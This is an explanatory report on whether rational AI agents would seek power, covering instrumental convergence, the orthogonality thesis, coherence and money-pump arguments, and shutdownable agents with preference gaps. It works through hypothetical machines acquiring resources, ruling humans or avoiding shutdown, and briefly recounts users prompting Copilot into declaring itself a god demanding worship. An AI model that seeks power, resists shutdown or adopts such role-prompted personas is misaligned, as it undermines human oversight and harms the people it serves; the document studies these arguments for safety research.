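# Would a Rational Artificial Agent Seek Power or Domination?

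## The question and the terms it uses

Whether a rational artificial agent would seek power is a question in decision theory and the philosophy of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its present academic form between 2008 and 2012. It matters outside philosophy because a leading argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic depends on the answer.

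Long before that, popular culture had answered with the picture of a machine that outgrows its makers in intelligence and concludes that it should rule them. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, illustrates this picture with HAL, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence network that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. In some versions the machine also demands worship. The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’* (2024) described users who told Microsoft's Copilot chatbot that its name was SupremacyAGI and that the law obliged all humans to worship it, after which it declared itself God and demanded fealty. Because the users had supplied the premise, the episode is evidence of what people can get a chatbot to write, not of a machine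 reasoning its way to a wish for worshippers.

A rational machine might reason its way to seeking domination in at least two ways. Perhaps reason itself makes ruling worth wanting, so that any sufficiently rational mind would come to want it. Or perhaps the machine wants something else, and ruling is the best available way to get it. Evidence for one of these possibilities would do little to support the other, and keeping them apart requires a few terms.

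### Agents, goals and two senses of "rational"

An agent is a system that has goals in the world and beliefs about the world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) adopts roughly this definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* A language model that only answers a question hardly qualifies, but a program does if it takes an objective from a user, uses the model to plan how to achieve it, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. The definition doesn't require an inner life, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, point out that the worry about power does not assume that AI systems are conscious or have humanlike desires.

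Tarsney thinks it is far from obvious that every very capable system must be an agent, though he expects people to build agents anyway because they are useful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, takes a stronger position in its statement *The Problem* (2024). It holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour.

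A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve something else it wants. For example, an AI that aims to prove theorems might want money to hire research assistants. An instrumental goal need not feel like an urge. Bostrom notes that most people in modern societies have reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a "drive" to do it.

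The word "rational" causes more trouble because it can mean two things. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means that suit one's goals, whatever they are. In an example from Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality*, someone is instrumentally irrational because they intend to buy groceries today and believe that this requires getting on the bike now, but do not intend to get on it. Substantive rationality is having the goals that reason requires, if reason requires any. A man who bets his life savings on a horse race may have consistent beliefs and intentions, but most people would still call his plan irrational because the reasons against it are so strong.

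A case that Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt from the philosopher Stephen Darwall shows that instrumental rationality has little to do with whether a goal is good. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If Jo does not intend to use a cleaver, Jo is instrumentally irrational. This does not mean Jo has any good reason to use one, and giving up the murder would remove the inconsistency just as well.

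Some philosophers use "rationality" only for coherence among an agent's attitudes, so two people who disagree about what a rational machine would do may only be using the word differently. Bostrom avoids this dispute by using "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", since that is the most relevant notion for predicting what a system would do. His choice seems right for the question about power. Even if some goals are contrary to reason, an agent that has such goals and is very skilled at achieving them would be irrational in one sense but no less capable.

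### Utility and expected utility

Decision theorists have a standard model of instrumental rationality under uncertainty. They represent an agent's preferences by giving each outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers the outcome: a walker who likes being dry and unburdened better than being dry with an umbrella in hand might give 10 to the one and 5 to the other. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers over the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an act A that could lead to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on,

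EU(A) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + p₃ × u₃ + …

where p₁ is the probability of outcome 1 if the agent does A, and u₁ is the utility of that outcome. In the model, a rational agent picks the act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6, and getting wet has a utility of 0.

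- Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker should take it. Now suppose the utilities are 8 for dry and unburdened, 4 for dry with the umbrella, and 2 for wet. The order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. An agent's choice can therefore depend on how strongly it prefers one outcome to another, even when the ranking stays fixed. Likewise, even if we know that an agent would most like the outcome in which it holds great power, we can't conclude from this alone that it would gamble on getting there.

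Tarsney points out that expected-utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so utility in this sense does not mean pleasure or profit. A person who prefers giving to charity over lavish dinners, or who prefers to die so that her child may live, can maximise expected utility by acting on that preference. An agent that prefers every outcome in which it does not rule others to every outcome in which it does can satisfy the model as fully as an agent that wants to rule.

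### Four claims about power

In this report, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. It does not require control over others. A person with savings, good health and a passport has more power than a person without them. Domination is control over other agents that they cannot check or escape. Using these definitions, the common picture of the ruling machine can be divided into four claims.

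1. Any rational agent wants power for its own sake.
2. Power would be useful to most rational agents.
3. Most rational agents would, all things considered, pursue power.
4. Most rational agents would pursue power as far as dominating humanity.

Only the claim that rational agents want power for its own sake is about their final goals. The claim that power would be useful is about whether having power would help an agent, and the other two are predictions about what agents would do.

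Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis claims that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Within one sentence, he goes from saying that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of success to inferring that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Usefulness and pursuit are easy to confuse, and the philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), and David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), both separate them. Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing something from pursuing it to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if the pursuit succeeded. Most people, for example, pursue money but never come close to pursuing it to that degree.

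The answer also depends on how power is defined. Gallow observes that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then power is useful by definition, as cost-free birthday candles are, and we can't predict behaviour from its usefulness. One agent's power in this sense also need not reduce another's. If "power" means having more options, whether it is useful is an open question, because more options take longer to consider and may provoke resentment among those who have fewer.

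Money illustrates the difference between the claims. Gallow grants that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but says he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it and he would probably fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that life as a billionaire has a utility of 100 for a certain person, her present life 60, and life after a failed attempt, with years of work lost, 40. If she gives herself a 1 per cent chance of success, trying has an expected utility of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6, compared with 60 for staying as she is. Being a billionaire would be useful to her, but trying to become one would be rational only if her chance of success were better than one in three.

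Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money, and hopes to be paid each month, but he won't pursue it regardless of the harm to others. He adds that most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, quite apart from their poor chances of achieving it.

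The human cases show only that the inference has a gap. Thorstad's scruples are among his goals, but a machine might have no scruples. It might also have much better odds of success than an aspiring billionaire. Anyone who infers "it would take over" from "power would be useful to it" also has to argue for premises about what the machine values and what it can do.

### Must, probably and could

Each of the four claims also changes with the strength of its verb, and much of the dispute depends on which verb the speaker has in mind.

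One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every rational agent *must* pursue power or survival, and Gallow gives some. For example, an agent whose only goal is to destroy itself, and which has the means to do so, has no reason to preserve itself. Gallow adds that this does not refute Bostrom, who wrote only that agents are "likely" to pursue such goals.

*Probably* is harder to assess because it needs a probability distribution over the goals an agent might have. Gallow and Tarsney both assume randomly drawn goals, which models ignorance of an agent's goals by favouring no outcome in advance. Real AI systems get their goals from training and design, so a result about randomly drawn goals may or may not carry over to them. "Probably" also has a weak and a strong reading. Gallow uses the weak one, counting an act as favoured if an agent choosing among *n* acts has a better than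 1-in-*n* chance of choosing it. With ten acts available, an act with a 15 per cent chance counts as favoured, even though the agent has an 85 per cent chance of doing something else.

The claim that a rational artificial agent *could* seek power is the weakest, since a single possible agent is enough to make it true. It can still be enough to justify caution. Bales and colleagues describe theorists who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely but take it seriously because they believe even small chances of disaster deserve study and reduction. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues similarly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He rejects both the view that dangerous AI behaviour "can't happen" and the view that training will inevitably make powerful systems seek power. He denies that misalignment, meaning roughly that a system's goals are not the ones its makers intended,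 is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but still calls it a real risk.

### Who defends the claims and who doubts them

MIRI is at the confident end of the range. Its researchers think superintelligent AI is very likely to have goals and very likely to have the wrong ones. They expect that building it with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, and the institute's leaders put the chance above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Bostrom argues, in more guarded language, that means such as survival and resources are useful to agents and that agents are likely to pursue them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose 2021 report set out the argument from power-seeking premise by premise, estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at above 10 per cent.

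Zador and LeCun, two of the best-known doubters, argue that an AI would not want to take over the world because "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination." Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, they say, and AI systems never went through evolution. This counts against the claim that rational agents want power for its own sake, but the leading defenders of the view that AI would seek power do not make that claim. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that a superintelligence would seek survival even with no innate instinct for it, since its goals would probably go unachieved if it did not survive. Both sides can agree that intelligence does not itself create a desire for power and still disagree about whether an intelligent agent would seek power as a means to its goals.

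Gallow and Thorstad respond to the defenders on those terms. Gallow finds that instrumental rationality tilts agents towards certain kinds of choice, but not towards acquiring resources or power as such. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney notes that such criticisms mainly find a lack of support for the claim that agents would seek power by default, rather than showing that it is false. He thinks the claim contains at least an element of truth. In his view, it may predict little, because one often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals, but it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

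## What coherent preferences require, and what they leave open

One argument that a rational agent would seek power starts from the consistency of its preferences. An agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes throw away things it values. Omohundro and Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable agent would stop doing this, and would then behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Their argument draws on a theorem about preferences that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Writers who accept the argument often suggest that such an agent would probably gather resources and resist shutdown.

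### The four axioms

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a single certain outcome counts as one too. Suppose a machine's future has three possible outcomes: it serves people, people leave it alone, or it rules them. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) sets out the four axioms, which are paraphrased below in plain words.

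- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: a preference for X over Y survives when the agent mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing. A machine that prefers serving to being left alone must also prefer a coin toss between serving and ruling to a coin toss between being left alone and ruling.
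- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. This means we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. The agent need not calculate these averages, because the theorem describes only the pattern of its preferences.

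The numbers come from the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the agent likes serving best and ruling least, and we give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. We then offer it a choice between being left alone for certain and a gamble that ends in serving with probability *p* and in ruling otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when *p* is 0.6, being left alone has a utility of 0.6. The scale is arbitrary. Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that we could double every utility or add a million to each without changing anything the agent does.

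The axioms restrict only how an agent's preferences fit together, so the model is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. If we swap "serving" and "ruling" wherever they occur in a coherent agent's preferences, the resulting agent is also coherent. Yudkowsky thinks coherence matters a great deal for predicting advanced AI, but he writes that the coherence theorem "says nothing about which things to value more than others".

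### One agent that refuses a crown and one that keeps paying

A machine that assigns utilities of 1 to serving, 0.6 to being left alone and 0 to ruling has coherent preferences. If someone offers to make it ruler and asks for nothing in return, it refuses, because its utility would fall from 1 to 0 if it is serving, or from 0.6 to 0 if it is being left alone. It would even give up something else it values to avoid ruling.

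The machine will still risk ruling if the chance of serving is high enough. If it is now alone, which is worth 0.6, it will accept a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of serving and a 30 per cent chance of ruling, because that gamble is worth 0.7. It will decline the gamble at even odds, when it is worth only 0.5. The machine may also want power that does not involve ruling. Suppose that with its present equipment it has a 50 per cent chance of serving and will otherwise be left alone, which gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If better equipment would raise the chance of serving to 90 per cent, the expected utility would rise to 0.96, so the machine has a reason to get the equipment.

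A second machine prefers ruling to serving, serving to being left alone, and being left alone to ruling, so its preferences are cyclical. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, defines a cyclical preference as a finite sequence in which the agent strictly prefers each item to the one before it, and the first item to the last. No assignment of utilities can fit these preferences, because the utility of ruling would have to be higher than itself.

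A trader who knows about the cycle can make money from it, using what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the machine starts out being left alone, with 100 coins, and the trader charges one coin per swap. The machine pays one coin to move from being left alone to serving, another to move from serving to ruling, and a third to move from ruling back to being left alone. It is now where it began, three coins poorer, though it did what it preferred at each step. After 33 rounds it has one coin left, which it spends on a move to serving, and then it has nothing left to trade with.

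The machine might try to avoid exploitation by never paying for anything. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rules this out with a further requirement of rationality that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some amount, perhaps a tiny one, that they would pay to get X instead. If the machine sets a lower price, the trader will only need more rounds to take all its money.

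Reversing any one of the machine's three preferences would stop the losses. If it preferred being left alone to serving, ruling would rank second. If it preferred serving to ruling, ruling would rank last, as it does for the machine that refuses the crown. Ruling would rank first only if the machine preferred it to being left alone. All three changes save the machine the same number of coins, so the pressure to avoid money pumps gives it a reason to become coherent but doesn't favor the change that puts ruling first.

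### Why capable agents might become coherent

The case for expecting coherence in advanced AI rests on more than cyclic preferences. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than if she had made no trades. Her strategy was dominated, meaning that another available strategy would have done better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Her trades fit no consistent exchange rate between apples and oranges. Yudkowsky argues that whenever someone's trades fit no consistent rate, some rearrangement of those trades must leave the person with more.

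This becomes a prediction if we add a second premise, that people work hard to make AI systems capable, keep the systems that work well, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If paying to go round in circles makes a system less capable, this effort ought to remove the tendency. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on a website of explanatory essays, concludes that strong optimisation should eliminate any incoherence simple enough for a human to foresee. The agent will therefore look coherent from a human point of view, though Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation.

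Critics have attacked both premises. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own work on power but calls it a substantive assumption. He doubts that the threat of sure losses can justify it, and cites critical appraisals by Thornley and by the philosopher Adam Bales.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's main objection is that no theorem establishes the first premise. He finds that none of the results cited by writers on AI safety proves that an agent must either be representable as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about exploitation. The "Dutch book" arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's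 preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked completeness.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent, and that slightly improving one option reveals the difference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once a dollar is added to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap will still choose something when it has to, but it violates completeness and so cannot be an expected-utility maximiser.

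Gaps also seem to make a money pump possible. Suppose the person has the egg and a dollar. She does not prefer them to the album, so she may swap both for the album. She does not prefer the album to the egg alone, so she may then swap the album for the egg. She now has only the egg, which she certainly likes less than what she started with.

But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album rather than swap it for the egg alone. Thornley proves that this policy protects an agent from every money pump that targets incompleteness, and that it never requires the agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are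 coming, and that it can work out what it would do later.

One objection is that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Thornley answers that a loss would then result from the agent's ignorance and need not reveal a defect in its preferences. This answer works better in a theory of rationality than in a forecast of how trained agents will behave, since training could penalise the loss whatever its cause. But the policy requires less foresight than the proof suggests. When each trade is a simple swap that the agent can decline, the agent only has to remember what it has given up. The woman with the album can turn down the bare egg even if she didn't foresee the offer.

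Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so if completeness fails, those axioms lose their support as well. The argument against strict cycles does not depend on completeness, so it still applies to the machine that went round in circles. But having no strict cycles is a much weaker condition than satisfying all four axioms.

Another weakness of continuity is that an agent can violate it without facing a guaranteed loss. Imagine a machine that likes serving best and being left alone second best, but rejects any gamble with even the slightest chance of its ruling. It violates continuity because no probability of serving, however high, would make it accept such a gamble. A trader could charge it a coin to remove a one-in-ten chance of ruling, or a one-in-a-billion chance. These payments may seem extravagant, but each one buys something the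 machine wants, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Its absolute refusal to rule is therefore incoherent by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, but the usual threat of exploitation gives it no reason to abandon that refusal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed Thornley's account of the literature in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. He offered a small theorem showing that an agent nobody can money-pump must avoid cycles, and he argued that an English summary of a theorem need not list every assumption. Thornley replied that Shah's theorem rules out only cycles, which falls well short of establishing expected-utility maximisation. By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics but differed over whether earlier writers had made a serious error. They also agreed that the case for AI risk cannot rest on coherence theorems alone and needs a separate argument that an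 AI will have goals.

Some researchers now want to build preference gaps into agents. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) describes an agent that has no preference between any two futures in which it is shut down at different times, but does have preferences between many futures in which it is shut down at the same time. In the paper, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Slightly improving one of two futures with different shutdown times does not make the agent prefer it, so the lack of preference is a gap rather than indifference. Such an agent has no preference for a later shutdown that could lead it to sacrifice something else for a delay. If the design works, incomplete preferences make the agent safer with respect to shutdown, where power-seeking is most worrying.

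### What exploitation costs and what it costs to avoid

The second premise, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, depends on how much exploitability would harm a capable system. Successful institutions can be exploitable. For example, suppose a company board of three directors is choosing among plans X, Y and Z. The first director ranks them Z, X, Y; the second X, Y, Z; and the third Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, the same cycle that lost the machine all its money. Boards still vote by majority in competitive markets, presumably because few people get the chance to exploit them or because voting has other advantages.

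Incoherent preferences harm an agent only when someone exploits them. The exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to offer. Most real exploitation works by other means. Fraudsters lie, employers use economic power, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Even an agent with perfectly coherent preferences is vulnerable to these methods. A developer with limited resources might do better to improve a system's understanding of the stock market than to remove the last inconsistencies from its preferences.

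Coherence also takes computation, and more of it as an agent distinguishes more possible states of the world. When an AI helps to design its successor, a coherent successor may act against the AI's own preferences. The machine with cyclical preferences, for example, prefers being left alone to ruling. If it built a coherent successor that ranked ruling first, serving second and being left alone third, the successor would spend resources on getting from being left alone to ruling, which its maker regards as a change for the worse.

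The pressure towards coherence remains, but this suggests that it is strongest where losses are frequent, large and easy to notice, and weak elsewhere. An AI that trades with people every day will probably learn not to sell something and then buy it back at a higher price. Its preferences about situations it has never faced, such as an opportunity to rule, could remain inconsistent or incomplete for a long time. Finding out how coherent the preferences of existing language models are requires measuring them.

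### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose the critics are wrong and advanced AI systems will all be expected-utility maximisers. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argues that we would still know nothing about what they would do. Take any agent whatsoever and write down its policy, meaning the action it would take after each possible history of events. Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

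U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any agent that behaved differently would score less. A robot that only turns on the spot for ten steps therefore gets the maximum score of 10, while one that turned for nine steps and then seized a power station would get 9.

The same construction applies to the victim of the money pump. If it gets a utility of 1 for each coin it pays to move round the circle, a hundred trades give it the full 100. It ends up with no coins but has achieved everything it wanted. Likewise, Alice's three missing apples are a loss only if she wanted apples. We can't call a strategy self-defeating without knowing what the agent cares about, and the coherence arguments apply only after that is settled.

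Shah explains that the theorem still has content, because his construction concerns an agent that we watch acting in a world without chance. In such a world, the axioms require only transitive preferences over outcomes, and if an outcome can be a whole history, we can always rank the history that occurred above the rest. The axioms constrain behaviour more when the agent reveals its preferences between gambles, and when we fix in advance what counts as the same outcome on two occasions. If "serving on Monday" and "serving on Tuesday" can be different outcomes, for example, hardly any behaviour will count as a cycle.

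Shah concludes that people might be able to build an AI that fits the expected-utility model but lacks the single-minded pursuit of goals that makes expected-utility maximisers seem dangerous. He disputes only the inference from intelligence to goals, and treats whether humans are likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate question.

Several replies accept his construction but deny that it settles much. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends such a connection, arguing that coherence may permit a form of behaviour and still discourage it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise separates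 the logical point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour from the hypothesis that agents tend to become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.

The hypothesis is plausible for agents that already care about results. If a machine wants coins for some purpose and notices that it keeps losing them in trades, it has a reason to change how it trades, and doing so will help it achieve that purpose. The spinning robot has no such reason. Becoming more coherent can sharpen an agent's existing goal, but the goal has to come from something else.

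Training is the most likely reason an AI system would care about results. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system according to how well its behaviour scores. Where the score depends on later results, a system that wanders in circles scores badly, so a preference for going in circles would be unlikely to survive such training. This is a good reason to doubt that real AI systems will resemble the spinning robot. But it depends on how people train AI, and a differently trained system could be just as coherent without caring about results.

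### What has to be added

Power-seeking follows only if the agent has goals about how the world turns out, beyond its own next action. Suppose a delivery machine values only whether its parcels arrive by the end of the year. It has a 70 per cent chance of delivering them all if it starts at once, and a 90 per cent chance if it first gains control of a second van. With utilities of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the second van raises its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.9. Another machine values only following its timetable at each step. It can already do so perfectly with the van it has, so it gains nothing from a second. Both machines have coherent preferences, but only the first has a reason to want more control over its surroundings.

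An agent can have goals about the future without seeking power, because one of those goals may be not to rule. So the argument that a rational agent would seek power also needs a premise about the content of the agent's goals. Tarsney and others supply one by assuming that goals are drawn at random.

People often have preferences about histories, and these need not be contrived. A chess player wants to win without cheating, and Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank reflects a concern with how he gets his money as well as how much he has. If we assume that an AI cares only about the final state of the world, we rule out the kind of preference that stops people from taking whatever would be useful to them. An AI might lack such preferences, but its coherence would not be evidence that it does.

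The delivery machine's circumstances matter as well. If taking the van had a good chance of provoking its owners to switch the machine off, starting the deliveries at once could be the better plan, even if the machine cared only about the parcels. The axioms determine how the machine should weigh that risk given its goals and beliefs, but not what those goals and beliefs are.

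## Whether intelligence determines what an agent wants

An agent with coherent preferences can want almost anything. But intelligence also involves extensive knowledge and good reasoning, and perhaps enough of both would lead every agent to the same goals. If so, a very intelligent machine might want to rule, or refuse to, because of something it had understood.

### Hume on reason and desire

The classic case against the idea that intelligence determines what an agent wants comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that reasoning works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects, but that neither gives anyone a motive. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out what sum will pay his debt, and the arithmetic would not interest him if he didn't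 care about paying. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another does not move a person who is indifferent to both. Reason can direct an impulse, but the impulse has to come from a desire, which Hume called a passion. He inferred that reason can't hold back a desire either, because only a contrary impulse could do that.

Hume also argued that a desire can't be false. A belief can misrepresent the world, but being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, represents nothing. We can call a desire unreasonable only when it rests on a mistake about what exists, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Someone who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop wanting it once he learns that it isn't. Without such a mistake, Hume thought, it isn't contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". He thought it no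 more contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, so his theory is as compatible with selflessness as with tyranny.

Hume thought people believe otherwise because some desires, such as benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children, can be so calm that people mistake them for reason. If he was right, people who find it obvious that a rational machine would be kind, or that it would resent its servitude, may be crediting reason with something that belongs to human nature.

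### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom made a narrower claim about machines, which he called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a possible agent can combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, so he reasons that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. For example, if a programmer reversed one sign in a chess program, it would search as hard for ways to lose as it used to search for ways to win.

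The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also warns that the thesis is about what is possible, not what is easy. Engineers who knew how to make a machine superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human, might still not know how to give it a goal that respects human beings.

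The philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but writes that, "taken literally", it is false. Some of his counterexamples are goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient is unlikely to remain efficient, and so is one that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another counterexample uses Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Suppose an agent wants to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove. If it became that version, it could no longer achieve its goal. Armstrong also sets aside goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. These exceptions don't show that intelligence rules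 out wanting power, because "control as much as possible" is a short goal that does not mention the agent's intelligence.

Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis by removing one objection to it. Someone might argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that cruelty is wrong, and that this belief alone would make it want to avoid cruelty. If Hume was right, no belief can do that without the help of a desire. But Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

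- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever the belief motivates it to do.
- An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs of the motivating kind.
- Engineers might be able to build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and still make it pursue whatever final goal they choose.

The overriding desire is the hardest of these to dismiss, since people often do what they believe is wrong because they want something else more.

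### The man who ignores Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some desires are irrational even though they involve no mistake about facts or means. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds his pain as much as anyone would, but when planning ahead, he would choose surgery without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday.

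On Hume's view, this preference is not contrary to reason, because the man knows exactly what will happen and chooses effective means to what he wants. Parfit thought it plainly irrational. Bostrom doesn't take sides, because his argument requires only that the man could be highly intelligent. The man could compare surgeons, negotiate the price and foresee every delay that might push the operation into Wednesday. If Parfit was right, the man lacks substantive rationality, though his instrumental rationality may still be perfect.

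A machine could be an excellent strategist whether or not it has the attitude to ruling others that reason requires. So even if we discovered which goals reason requires, we could not infer from that alone what intelligent machines will want.

### Possible, practical and probable

People who say they accept the orthogonality thesis may have any of three claims in mind:

- Possibility: highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal could exist.
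- No extra difficulty: an agent with a strange goal need not be more complicated or less capable than other agents, beyond whatever difficulty there is in achieving the goal itself.
- Independence: among the agents that people actually build, intelligence and goals will be unrelated.

Armstrong's main argument for the possibility claim starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would pursue any reward signal about as well as any agent could. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, but we can imagine a being with such unlimited resources designing a practical machine that shares its goal. The best machine it could design would be a highly intelligent agent with that goal. To deny the possibility claim, one would have to name a goal for which neither this designer nor a human society with a million years to work on the problem could build such an agent.

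He also offers an argument closer to engineering. Suppose people can build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. They could connect it to an ordinary machine with any goal. The machine would query the oracle about the consequences of each available action, then take the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would pursue that goal with superhuman intelligence. This argument is persuasive if the oracle answers every question. An oracle with moral goals might refuse to help a would-be tyrant, so the argument assumes that engineers can separate the ability to predict from any concern about how people use the predictions.

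Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues that wanting a strange goal for its own sake makes it no harder to reason about how to achieve it. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. The claim would be false if such a machine had to be unable to see that paperclips are pointless, and if this made it a worse thinker than someone who made them for pay. The claim is compatible with Bostrom's warning about engineering, since a machine that cared about people might work as well as any other and still be very hard to create.

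These arguments do not establish that intelligence and goals are independent, and Bostrom and Armstrong both make claims that count against it. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human-like values. Armstrong expects a particular team using particular methods to build the first advanced AI systems, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. He also weakened his claim about what people could build. In an earlier online draft, also called *General purpose intelligence*, he argued that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with any goal. The published paper changes this to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals", and he grants that his arguments make this more likely but do not prove it.

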